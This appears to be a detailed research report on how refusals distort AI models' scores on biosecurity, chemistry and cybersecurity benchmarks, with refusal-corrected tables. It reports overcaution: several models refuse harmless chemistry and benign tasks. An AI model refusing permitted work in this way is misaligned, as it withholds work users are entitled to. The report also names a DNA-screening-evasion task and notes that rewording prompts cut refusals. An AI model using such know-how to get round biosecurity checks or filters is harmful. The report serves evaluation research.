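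Counting refusals as correct gives the highest score a model could have got, so it's a sensible precaution for a company deciding how heavily to guard the model. It's a poor way to rank models, because a model that refused every question would score 100%, and a less knowledgeable model can outscore a more knowledgeable one by refusing more questions. GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest of the three new models by this method, at 84.1%, but that doesn't show it was the most knowledgeable.

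### Why WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench scores rarely come with refusal counts

Published refusal rates are much harder to find for two of the best-known biology benchmarks: WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, and LAB-Bench, FutureHouse's set of questions about biological research. Several testing and reporting practices help explain why.

One possible reason reports lack refusal counts is that they leave out most details of how a test was run. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a part of LAB-Bench about faulty laboratory protocols. No test in the report on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro met more than 5 of 19, and none in the report on Claude Opus 4 met more than 11 of 23.

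Another is that developers often test knowledge and refusal separately. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk report covering many models, gives only accuracy for its chemistry knowledge tests. It measures refusals on other sets of openly harmful requests, where a high refusal rate is the desired result. Those rates varied widely. Llama-3.1-8b refused 92.7% of requests on one set, while Qwen-2.5-7b-instruct refused 31.1% on another. But a model that refuses an openly harmful request may still answer a multiple-choice question about related science, so these rates can't be used to estimate how often models refused questions on the knowledge tests.

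Reports that count refusals may not count them on every test. For example, the biology chapter of *Beam Model Technical Report* counts them on World Class Biology but not on the three multiple-response tests.

Missing refusal counts matter most when a score falls just below a threshold. OpenAI rewrote 108 ProtocolQA questions in open-answer form and set its threshold at 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. GPT-5.6 Sol scored best of the three new models, at 43.5%. OpenAI used four tests for its High biology threshold, and the models fell short only on this one, for which OpenAI gives no refusal count.

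Refusals could explain the shortfall only if GPT-5.6 Sol refused at least 10.5% of the questions and would have got all of them right. If it would have done no better on the refused questions than on the others, the required rate rises to about 19%. Rates that high seem unlikely because the questions concern common published protocols, but counting the refusals would settle it. Scores on the other three tests are already above their thresholds, so finding more refusals could only strengthen that result.

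### WMDP-Chem: a scoring method with no room for refusals

Some WMDP results have no refusal count because the scoring method makes refusal impossible. The clearest example is the WMDP-Chem result for Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection. WMDP-Chem has 408 four-option questions on knowledge related to chemical weapons, excluding anything too sensitive to publish. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, a scoring program shows Beam a question and the four options, followed by the word "Answer:". The program then reads the probability that Beam assigns to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text and takes the most probable letter as the answer, so Beam never writes a reply in which it could refuse.

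For each question x, the program records the letter ℓ with the highest log p(ℓ | x), where p is the probability given by the model. Suppose Beam would begin a refusal 98% of the time and gives the four letters a combined probability of 2%. If C gets 1% and each of the other letters gets less, the program records C. This method always gives a refusal rate r of 0, because it records an answer to every question even for a model that would refuse them all in conversation.

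Beam scored 62.4%, near the bottom of its comparison group. Scores in the group ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%, with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 the highest. Refusals can't explain Beam's low ranking. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports a score of 43.3% for human experts.

The method has its own weaknesses. It takes the most probable letter straight after "Answer:", so the model can't reason first, and many current models do better when they can. Safety training might also change which letter is most probable, which would lower the score without a visible refusal. The evaluator also needs access to the model's probabilities, which anyone running an open-weight model has but customers of a closed model often don't.

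A likelihood score also isn't comparable with a score from written replies. If Beam scored 62.4% by likelihood and a closed model scored 55% on written replies with 15% refusals, the closed model's score would be about 65% after correcting for refusals. Refusals could therefore account for all of Beam's apparent 7-point lead.

Reflection rates Beam's chemical-weapons risk as Limited, meaning that Beam adds nothing material to what comparable open-weight models already offer. Reflection bases this rating on the WMDP-Chem result and an outside assessment. At least for the WMDP-Chem result, there is no concern that refusals masked the model's knowledge, as there usually is with cautious models.

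### ChemAbacus: refusals on harmless chemistry

The best published count of refusals in chemistry comes from a test with no obvious hazard in it. Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026), in *onepot-Bench 0*, tested 13 models on chemistry tasks for the company Onepot AI. One part, ChemAbacus, has 800 questions that each give a molecule in SMILES, a notation that writes a chemical structure as a line of text, and ask for a basic property such as its weight or number of rings.

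Claude Fable 5 was the model with a notable refusal rate, and it refused more often when set to do more reasoning. Wang and colleagues scored it twice, once with refusals marked wrong and once with Claude Opus 5 answering the refused questions. The refusal-corrected column below is calculated from their figures.

| Reasoning effort | Refused, of 800 | Fable 5, raw | Fable 5, refusal-corrected | Fable 5 with Opus 5 as fallback | Opus 5 alone |
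|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 38 (4.8%) | 85.8% | 90.1% | 90.1% | 92.0% |
| Medium | 60 (7.5%) | 86.5% | 93.5% | 93.0% | 94.8% |
| High | 75 (9.4%) | 87.5% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 95.9% |

The questions Fable 5 refused weren't especially difficult. At high effort, falling back to Opus 5 added 8.9 of a possible 9.4 points, so Opus 5 answered about 95% of the refused questions correctly. At the other two settings, it answered roughly 87% and 91% correctly. If Fable 5 would have done about as well, refusals lowered its score by 4 to 9 points.

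Refusals also hid most of the benefit of extra reasoning. From low to high effort, raw accuracy rose by only 1.7 points, while the score with fallback rose by 6.3 points. On the hundred questions about counting rings, the score with fallback was 99% or 100% at every effort level. Fable 5's raw score fell from 91% to 84% as effort increased, so a reader who saw only the raw scores would conclude that more reasoning made the model worse at counting rings.

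At high effort, about four-fifths of the lost score came from biologics, which are medicines made from biological molecules and tend to be large. They make up a fifth of the questions. Fable 5 scored 60% on them with refusals marked wrong and 95% with fallback, while the gap was at most 4 points in every other group. The safeguards may have reacted to the molecules looking biological, since none of the questions ask how to make or use them. Fable 5 had shown a similar pattern on MedQA, where most of the questions it refused were basic science.

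With each model at its best setting, Fable 5 comes ninth of 13 on raw accuracy. It comes first with fallback, which uses Opus 5's answers to the 75 questions Fable 5 refused. If Opus 5's own score includes the same 75 answers, Fable 5's 0.5-point lead over Opus 5 comes entirely from the other 725 questions. That lead is about four questions, which could be chance. At low and medium effort, the same calculation puts Fable 5 behind by about 15 questions.

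### Toxicity and laboratory safety questions

Counts on chemistry questions that touch on hazards are few, and most of them are small.

*Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (2026) tests what models know about smells. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to classify the odour of a nerve agent, and at its highest setting it also refused a question about a pesticide. It lost two correct answers on the odour classification task as a result. Every other model family in the study answered the same questions correctly, and the older Claude Opus 4.5 also answered them without refusing. Knowing whether a toxic chemical has a smell helps people detect it, so the questions have an ordinary safety use.

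In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 28 questions about which smell receptors a molecule activates, replying that it couldn't determine the answer. These replies reflect a lack of knowledge, not a safety concern. An evaluator who searches for "I cannot" would count them as refusals, and correcting for those refusals would wrongly raise the model's score.

ChemBench, a broad test of chemical knowledge, has had the same problem on a larger scale. According to the smell study, safety filters lowered models' scores on ChemBench's toxicity questions, but it doesn't report by how much.

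*Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (2024) introduced MaCBench, a test that combines images and text. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused half of its laboratory safety questions (about 19 of 38), which could have lowered its score on them by as much as 50 percentage points. It also refused 22.4% of a related set of comparison questions. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused none in either set.

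GPT-4o also refused 49.5% of the questions about the symmetry of crystal structures. According to the study, safety training probably caused the refusals, but that's hard to believe for crystal symmetry. GPT-4o replied that it couldn't answer that type of question, which may just mean that the task was too hard for it. If so, these replies are closer to Sonnet 4.5's admissions of ignorance and shouldn't count as refusals.

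### Requests to make controlled and toxic substances

Wang and colleagues also measured refusals directly in SynthRefusal, a part of their benchmark. They prompted models to explain how to make 282 substances, from harmless compounds to chemical-warfare agents, and recorded whether the models complied. They didn't grade the answers for correctness, so refusals couldn't lower a score, but the results show which subjects trigger refusals. The table gives the refusal rates of six models at high reasoning effort.

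| Model | Harmless | Banned in sport | Poisons | Explosives | Controlled drugs | Chemical-warfare agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 96% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39% | 73% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 42% | 92% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 16% | 70% | 80% | 66% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 15% | 54% | 80% | 84% | 83% |
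| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 0% | 38% | 40% | 22% | 66% |

These rates are a poor guide to refusals on knowledge tests. Muse Spark 1.1 refused 96% of requests to make harmless substances, but it scored 92.4% on ChemAbacus, so it can't have refused more than 7.6% of those questions. Models refuse far more readily when asked how to make a molecule than when asked how many rings it has. GPT-5.5's 97% refusal rate for chemical-warfare agents therefore doesn't imply a similar rate on WMDP-Chem.

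The percentages also leave out partial disclosures, in which a model reveals some relevant chemistry before it refuses or a filter cuts it off. Wang and colleagues remove these replies from the calculation and count a refusal as "clean" only if it gives nothing away. For GPT-5.6 Sol on poisons, 43% of all replies were partial disclosures and about 31% were clean refusals, so roughly 74% ended in a refusal or a cutoff. The table shows 54% because it gives clean refusals as a share of the remaining 57% of replies.

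Counting partial disclosures as refusals can reverse a trend. As reasoning effort rose from low to high, Fable 5's clean refusals on harmless substances rose from 26% to 39%, while its partial disclosures fell from 32% to 5%. The combined share of harmless requests that ended in refusal fell from about 50% to about 42%. (Both totals are approximate because the published rates are averages over four ways of naming each substance.) A marker who gave credit for the useful part of a partial disclosure would find a smaller loss than either rate suggests.

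A second set of 201 designer drugs, most of them chemically related to controlled substances, tests whether models recognise danger in unfamiliar molecules. GPT-5.5 separated harmless from controlled substances very well on the first set but did noticeably worse on this one. Wang and colleagues suspect that it mostly recognises known molecules rather than working out the hazard. If they are right, and the same holds on knowledge tests, such a model will tend to refuse questions about the most familiar substances, which it would answer more accurately than the rest. Even the refusal-corrected score would then be too low.

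## How often do models refuse cybersecurity tasks, and what does it cost them?

On several cybersecurity tests from 2024 and 2025, models refused so rarely that their scores hardly changed. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic put stricter filters around their newest models, and by July one of those models was refusing 91% of its attempts at a well-known hacking test and another was refusing 100%. An older OpenAI model solved 94% of its attempts at the same test.

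### What the tests ask for

The simplest cybersecurity tests are knowledge questions, such as which port number secure web pages normally use. In others, the model has to write or repair code, for instance to fix an online shop that shows customers each other's invoices.

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the organisers plant a flaw in a program or website and hide a secret string, called the flag, behind it. To read the string, the model has to find the flaw and write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Simulated network attacks chain many such steps together on practice networks called cyber ranges. Developers often combine these formats. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, covers knowledge tests, capture-the-flag exercises and Meta's own exploit tasks.

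Capture-the-flag exercises and simulated attacks are agentic tasks. In many of them, a model gets full marks for submitting the right string and no credit for partial progress, even if it completes nine steps out of ten.

### PentestEval: six refusals in 648 runs

Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems with permission and report the weaknesses. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divided this job into stages and built 346 tasks around 12 vulnerable practice systems. Nine models, none newer than August 2025, had to list possible weaknesses, discard those that didn't apply, choose which to try first, write an exploit, and repair exploits that failed.

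Yang and colleagues counted 6 refusals in 648 initial runs of the two exploit stages (0.93%). In the 324 runs of exploit writing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused three times and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b once. In the 324 runs of exploit repair, GPT-OSS-120b and GPT-4o each refused once. No model refused in the other three stages.

Refusals were so rare that they could lower scores across the two stages by at most 0.93 points. The effect is probably smaller, because only about 26% of the exploits the models wrote worked. If the models would have succeeded at the same rate on the four exploits they refused to write, counting those refusals as failures would lower the average for that stage by 1.23% × 26%, or about 0.3 points.

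Refusals don't lower the published scores even that much, because Yang and colleagues repeated each refused run with the same input and didn't count the refusal as a failure. This works well when a model refuses only occasionally, since the repeat supplies the missing answer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often than average. If the runs were split evenly between models, it refused 3 of its 36 exploit-writing runs, or about 8%. It also tied for the lowest score at that stage, with 11% of its exploits working. Outright refusals can't explain that score, because of the repeats. Less obvious refusals might, since Yang and colleagues counted a refusal only when the model clearly didn't attempt the task. Another possible explanation is that they limited Claude's replies to 1,024 tokens (several hundred words), a much tighter limit than the other models had, which may have cut some exploits short.

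### Other counts from 2024 to mid-2026

Refusal counts from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional competitions. Their early prompts drew refusals, so they reworded the prompt to make clear that the exercise was legitimate. After that, only Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused, and only rarely. The best model solved 17.5% of the tasks, so a model that refused a task would probably have failed it anyway.

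*CyberSecEval 2* (2024) measured the false refusal rate, the share of harmless security requests that a model declines because they resemble requests for help with an attack. Several models declined less than 15% of these requests, while CodeLlama-70B declined 70%. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 sets of test prompts, describes the rate as a measure of the trade-off between safety and usefulness. Refusals on this test don't lower any ability score, but a model with a rate as high as CodeLlama-70B's would probably also decline many questions on a knowledge test.

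A model's refusal rate can depend as much on the program it runs in as on the model itself. *BountyBench* (2025) had agents find, exploit and repair flaws in real software. OpenAI's o3 refused 14.1% of the time in OpenAI's Codex CLI, a programming tool, but only 0.37% of the time in another program, C-Agent. The smaller o4-mini refused 11.2% of the time in Codex CLI, and none of the other agents refused. *BountyBench* attributes the difference to Codex CLI's built-in instructions for the model to be "safe and helpful". A refused attempt produced no exploit, so refusals could have lowered o3's score by up to 14 percentage points in Codex CLI and by less than half a point in C-Agent.

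A task's setting can affect refusal rates even more. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 20 web-security challenges, five times each. When simple practice servers appeared under real web addresses, refusal rates ranged from 3% to 100%. In a more realistic setting, six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the time, while GPT-5.2 refused 62%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every challenge in the first setting and none in the second, so a single refusal rate for that model would mean very little.

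Jones and colleagues also measured ability separately, on the same practice servers in a plain test setting. They multiplied it by the share of challenges the model didn't refuse and called the result "utility", which is the raw-accuracy formula, (1 − r) × a, with this separately measured ability as a. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85% of the challenges and had a utility of 13%, which implies an ability of about 87%. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13% and had a utility of 74%, which implies about 85%. The two models were about equally able, but refusals lowered Claude's score by roughly 74 points and Gemini's by about 11.

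A high refusal rate can also have little effect on scores. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports the percentage of runs that reached the last step of a long chain, first counting refused runs and then excluding them. In one experiment the percentages were 72% and 81%, which implies that agents refused about 11% of runs and that this lowered the success rate by 9 points. In another they were 1% and 6%. Allowing for rounding, agents refused between 73% and 92% of those runs, but this lowered the success rate by only about 5 points because they rarely succeeded even when they tried.

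### Cybench in July 2026

By 2026, the strongest models could solve most of Cybench, so they would probably have solved the tasks they refused. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran 39 Cybench tasks three times each, for 117 attempts per model. Their program stopped an attempt at the first refusal it detected, and they counted refused attempts as failures. The last three columns of the table are calculated from their published figures.

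| Model | Refused, of 117 | Solved | Raw accuracy | Refusal-corrected accuracy | Possible full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 110 | 94.0% | 100% | 94.0% to 100% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 101 | 86.3% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 93 | 79.5% | 86.9% | 79.5% to 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 89 | 76.1% | 79.5% | 76.1% to 80.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 77 | 65.8% | 98.7% | 65.8% to 99.1% |
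| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 11 | 9.4% | 100% | 9.4% to 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0 | 0% | none | 0% to 100% |

All seven of GPT-5.5's failures were refusals. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 39 attempts and failed only one of the others. Its raw accuracy is 10 points below Claude Opus 4.8's, but it would have finished ahead if it had solved at least 18 of the attempts it refused, even if Opus 4.8 had solved all five that it refused.

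The corrected score of 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol is much weaker evidence, because it comes from only 11 attempts, and those may be the ones that looked least like an attack. Fable 5 has no corrected score. Kassianik and colleagues attribute its 0% to the filter and don't take it as evidence that the model lacks ability.

Another published score also suggests that Sol's 9.4% is a poor measure of its skill. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of reported results, lists Sol's score as 93% on CVE-Bench, which uses known flaws in real web applications. The tests are different, so the gap between the two scores doesn't measure the effect of refusals.

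In *CyberDualEval*, another 2026 test, 5,586 of the 5,614 refusals by closed models (99.5%) came from outside the model, through provider filters or switches to a fallback model. Five models refused every request for a proof of concept, a demonstration that a flaw is real. They could therefore earn marks on only 430 of the 587 requests that the benchmark classed as safe at one of its thresholds, which capped their score on those requests at 73%.

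### The same models after account verification

Around 20 July, the account that Kassianik and colleagues used passed the first tier of OpenAI's Trusted Verification, an identity check for customers. They then reran the three GPT-5.6 models and also repeated a defensive test, Splunk's Boss of the SOC, in which the model answers 31 questions about two cyberattacks by searching security logs.

| Model | Cybench, before | Cybench, after | Defensive test, before | Defensive test, after |
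|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 85.5% | 92.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 72.6% | 83.7% | 71.2% |

If Sol's second Cybench score is its full score, refusals had lowered its earlier score by about 78 points, and it would have solved about 86% of the attempts it refused (91 of 106). The same calculation for Terra gives 59% (23 of 39), far below the 98.7% it achieved on the attempts it didn't refuse, so its refusal-corrected score would have been about 13 points too high.

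Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute these changes to verification alone, since the later test date and OpenAI's own systems may also have affected the results. Luna's Cybench score fell by 7 points, which fewer refusals can't explain. All three models also lost 12 to 14 points on the defensive test, where none of them had refused anything in the first run, so something else seems to have lowered the later scores. If it affected Cybench too, the second run understates how much refusals lower scores, and the corrected scores may be more accurate than they look. Still, it's hard to see what besides fewer refusals could have produced most of Sol's 78-point rise.

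The defensive test also shows that the filters mostly blocked hacking tasks and rarely affected defensive work. Before verification, Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts at hacking tasks and none of 93 attempts at investigating an attack. Fable 5 refused all 117 hacking attempts and 5 of the 93 investigation attempts, and it still scored 88.4% on the defensive test.

### When a block comes midway

On a written biology test, a refusal replaces one answer and costs at most one question. An agent working on a cyber task may send dozens of requests, and a filter can block any of them. If each request has a chance p of a block, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one block in n requests is:

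1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each request has a 1% chance of being blocked, an agent that makes 20 requests has an 18% chance of being blocked at least once, and one that makes 145 has a 77% chance. Both request counts are realistic, since GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged about 21 and 145 tool calls per Cybench attempt, respectively. On an all-or-nothing task, a single block can cause an almost finished attempt to score zero.

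Some refusals still come at the start of a task. Fable 5 refused every Cybench task before using a tool, and Sol averaged only 1.4 tool calls per attempt when run from an account that had not yet been verified.

The best evidence on later blocks comes from *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which asked five agents to find and demonstrate flaws in 13 Android apps. Each agent made 100 attempts of up to two hours. The OpenAI and Anthropic accounts had passed the companies' checks for security work, but provider blocks still affected 24 of the 96 Claude Opus 4.8 runs with transcripts and 42 of the 99 for Claude Opus 5. The transcripts for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.2 contained no refusals.

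Of the 66 affected runs, 51 ended with the block. Eleven of the 66 still succeeded, because the agent had saved a working exploit before the block or carried on after it. Zhang and colleagues didn't estimate what the two Claude agents would have scored without blocks, but their counts allow a rough calculation.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs, of 100 | 23 | 26 |
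| Success rate in blocked runs | 4 of 24 (17%) | 7 of 42 (17%) |
| Success rate in all other runs | 19 of 76 (25%) | 19 of 58 (33%) |
| Estimated successes without blocks | about 25 | about 33 |
| Most successes possible without blocks | 43 | 61 |

The estimate assumes that the blocked runs would have succeeded as often as the others. On that basis, blocks lowered Opus 4.8's score by about 2 points and Opus 5's by about 7. Without them, Opus 5 would have moved from third place to first, ahead of GPT-5.5 (30 successful runs) and GPT-5.6 Sol (29). The real loss could be larger, because a filter may be most likely to block an agent that is close to a working exploit.

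In *CyberDualEval*, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra left working results in their folders in 12 phases that ended in refusal. An evaluator who assumes that a refused phase produced nothing would miss these results. The original Cybench can also capture partial work, by splitting a task into subtasks and scoring each one. An agent that completes four of five subtasks before a block would score 80% on the subtasks and zero on the whole task.

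Evaluators in the two fields also treat refused runs differently. Wintermute and colleagues exclude them when calculating the pass rate of biology agents, which makes that figure closer to refusal-corrected accuracy. Kassianik and colleagues count them as failures, so their figure is raw accuracy. A higher pass rate in biology therefore wouldn't show that a model is better at biology than at hacking.

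### What a public score can show

The gap between what a model can do and what the public can use it for is especially wide for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes a separate cyber evaluation in July that also used models with their safety filters off.

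A low score for the public version of Astra would therefore reflect only what an ordinary customer gets. A high score would be better evidence of what the model can do, since refusals normally only lower scores. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 94% on Cybench despite seven refusals, so it can solve nearly all of those tasks.

A score therefore needs a date and an access level as well as a model name, since "GPT-5.6 Sol on Cybench" could mean 9.4% or 87.2%. Verified access doesn't guarantee a full score, as the blocks on the two Claude agents in *MobileCybench* show. Models can also refuse tasks even with the filters off. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) studies these refusals by comparing security agents with and without safety training.

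## Does the format of the question change the refusal rate?

Many people believe that models answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects and refuse open-ended ones, and there are good reasons to expect this. Choosing a letter reveals far less than writing a protocol, so there is less to withhold. A model told to reply with A, B, C or D also can't refuse without breaking that instruction.

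SecureBio's results are mixed on whether models refuse open-answer questions more often. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the multiple-response Human Pathogen test but only about 16% of the open-answer World Class Biology test, while GPT-5.5 refused slightly more of the open-answer test. Neither result establishes the effect of format, because the Human Pathogen test also covers a more dangerous subject. To isolate that effect, an evaluator has to ask the same questions in both formats.

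### The same WMDP questions with and without options

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, all 3,668 WMDP questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in both multiple-choice and open form. For the open version, they removed the four options and reworded the 830 questions (23%) that depended on them, for example changing "Which of the following genes" to "What genes".

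In the multiple-choice version, they told the model to output only a letter and recorded the most probable first piece of text in its reply. They counted anything other than A, B, C or D as a refusal, so unlike the method used for Beam, this one could record refusals. In the open version, they collected several replies to each question and searched them for phrases such as "I cannot". The rates below are calculated from their counts.

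| Model | Open replies | Refused | Refusal rate, open | Refusal rate, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36,680 | 3,713 | 10.1% | near zero |
| Qwen3-8B | 29,344 | 375 | 1.3% | near zero |

Both models refuse more often in the open format, though for Qwen the difference is only about one percentage point. Refusals could lower Llama's score by up to 10 points in the open format and by almost nothing in the other format. The measured refusal rates for the open format may be somewhat low, because a phrase search misses hedged refusals.

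The instruction to reply with only a letter affected refusals more than the answer options did. Epifantsev and colleagues showed this on 154 questions that Llama mostly refused in the open format but got right as multiple choice. When they gave the question and options with no instruction about the answer, the probability that Llama would start with "I", the usual first word of its refusals, was about 50%. Telling it to reply with only a letter cut this to about 5%. Telling it only that the question was multiple choice left the probability between 34% and 52%.

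Refusal rates on multiple-choice tests may therefore differ greatly depending on whether the model must answer with only a letter or can write other text first. Epifantsev and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning, which many evaluators of newer models leave on.

Studies of less dangerous subjects also suggest that models refuse more when the prompt is less strict about the form of the answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that, on survey questions about sensitive topics, every model but one refused most often under the loosest answer instructions. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), models judged whether texts were offensive, and Llama2-13B refused 74% of the time when the prompt didn't force an answer. Strictness made little difference on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, so the answer form may matter only when the content gives the model some reason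 to refuse.

### Why would choosing a letter suppress a refusal?

A language model processes text through a series of layers, and Epifantsev and colleagues estimated what the model would write if it stopped after each one. On multiple-choice questions, Llama settled on an answer letter between layers 15 and 18, whether or not it usually refused the open-ended version of the same question. On open-ended questions it usually refused, the probability of a refusal rose gradually from about layer 11.

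They then switched off the ten components that contributed most to choosing a letter. On questions that Llama usually refused in open form, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 77% to 65%, and the probability of a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. Switching off ten random components in the same layers changed little. This is fairly good evidence that choosing a letter suppresses refusal in Llama, but most of the refusals didn't come back. In Qwen, they didn't come back at all, so the explanation may not apply to other models.

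### What the two formats reveal about refused questions

The comparison also gives some rare evidence about q, the accuracy a model would have had on the questions it refused. Epifantsev and colleagues grouped the questions by how often each model refused them in the open format, then checked its multiple-choice answers. Accuracy was about the same in every group. In several subjects, it was at least as high on the questions the model mostly refused as on those it never refused.

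For these two models, q therefore seems close to a (the accuracy on answered questions), so refusal-corrected accuracy should be close to the full score. However, this was measured on multiple-choice questions. Writing a correct answer from scratch is harder, and could be harder still on the questions the models refused.

Removing the answer options can change a model's score for reasons other than refusals, so the difference between its multiple-choice and open-answer scores doesn't measure the effect of refusals alone. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared the two formats on matched questions with five models. Scores in the open format were 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but 4.8 points higher on a test of social bias and 19.6 points higher on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

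None of these figures is a refusal rate. Part of each gap may also come from the marking, since a program read the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones. Gringras found that counting refusals by keyword would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings, which is a reason to treat the exact WMDP rates with some caution.

### ABC-Bench: one format, refusal rates from 0% to 100%

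The WMDP study keeps the subject fixed and changes the format. ABC-Bench allows roughly the opposite comparison, because its three tasks are all agentic but differ in how dangerous they look. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, gave eight models these tasks:

- **Fragment Design:** design short pieces of DNA that a supplier could make and a laboratory could join into a longer sequence.
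- **Screening Evasion:** design DNA pieces that the checks suppliers use to catch dangerous orders would miss.
- **Liquid Handling Robot:** write a program that makes a laboratory robot carry out a routine DNA-joining procedure.

The models could run code and use other software. A program scored each submission from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Each model did each task ten times. A task could include up to ten variants, such as different DNA sequences, so refusal rates like 58% are possible with only ten runs.

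| Model | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 52% | 90% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1% | 1% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 refused none of the robot runs, more than half of the Fragment Design attempts and every attempt at Screening Evasion. For the models that refuse at all, the subject makes a large difference even when the format stays much the same. The robot task and Fragment Design involve the same standard laboratory method, but SecureBio describes the Fragment Design sequences as viral, which may have triggered the refusals.

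### Fragment Design scores with and without refusals

Liu and colleagues exclude refused attempts from their published scores. The last two columns of this table are calculated from those scores and the refusal rates. In the first of these columns, each refusal scores zero.

| Model | Refused | Score on answered attempts | Score with refusals as zero | Possible full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 to 1.00 |
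| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.66 to 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1% | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 to 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 52% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.34 to 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 to 0.85 |

Opus 4.6 answered 42% of the attempts and got full marks on all of them, so its score with refusals counted as zero is 0.42 × 1.00 = 0.42. That moves it from first place to sixth. GPT-5.4 answered 72% and averaged 0.91 on those, so its score is 0.72 × 0.91 = 0.66, and it moves from fourth to fifth. If each model would have done as well on the attempts it refused as on those it answered, refusals lowered Opus 4.6's score by 0.58 and GPT-5.4's by 0.25.

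The 12 human experts who tried the task averaged 0.33, with a standard error of 0.12. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.6 match that average when refusals are scored as zero, and score about twice that average when only answered attempts are counted.

Liu and colleagues instead compare the models with the median expert and find that every model did better. For Fragment Design, this holds even if refusals count as zero, because the median expert probably scored zero. The published mean, standard error and percentiles are consistent with seven of the 12 experts scoring about 0, four about 0.75 and one 1. If those were the scores, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 beat 11 experts when only answered attempts are counted, but only seven when refusals count as zero.

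So many zeros also suggest that the human scores understate what experts can do. The experts had up to five hours per task and were required to submit a Python script, although a biologist would normally use a dedicated design program for this work. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that the models outpaced the experts most consistently at coding.

Refusals had little effect on scores in the robot task. Only GPT-5.4 refused, which lowered its score from 0.73 to 0.66, still far above the human average of 0.20.

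### Screening Evasion: no score to correct

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at Screening Evasion, even though Liu and colleagues had written the prompt to hide its purpose. All three score 0 when refusals are counted as zero. Like Claude Fable 5 on Cybench, they have no refusal-corrected score, so there is no estimate of their ability on this task.

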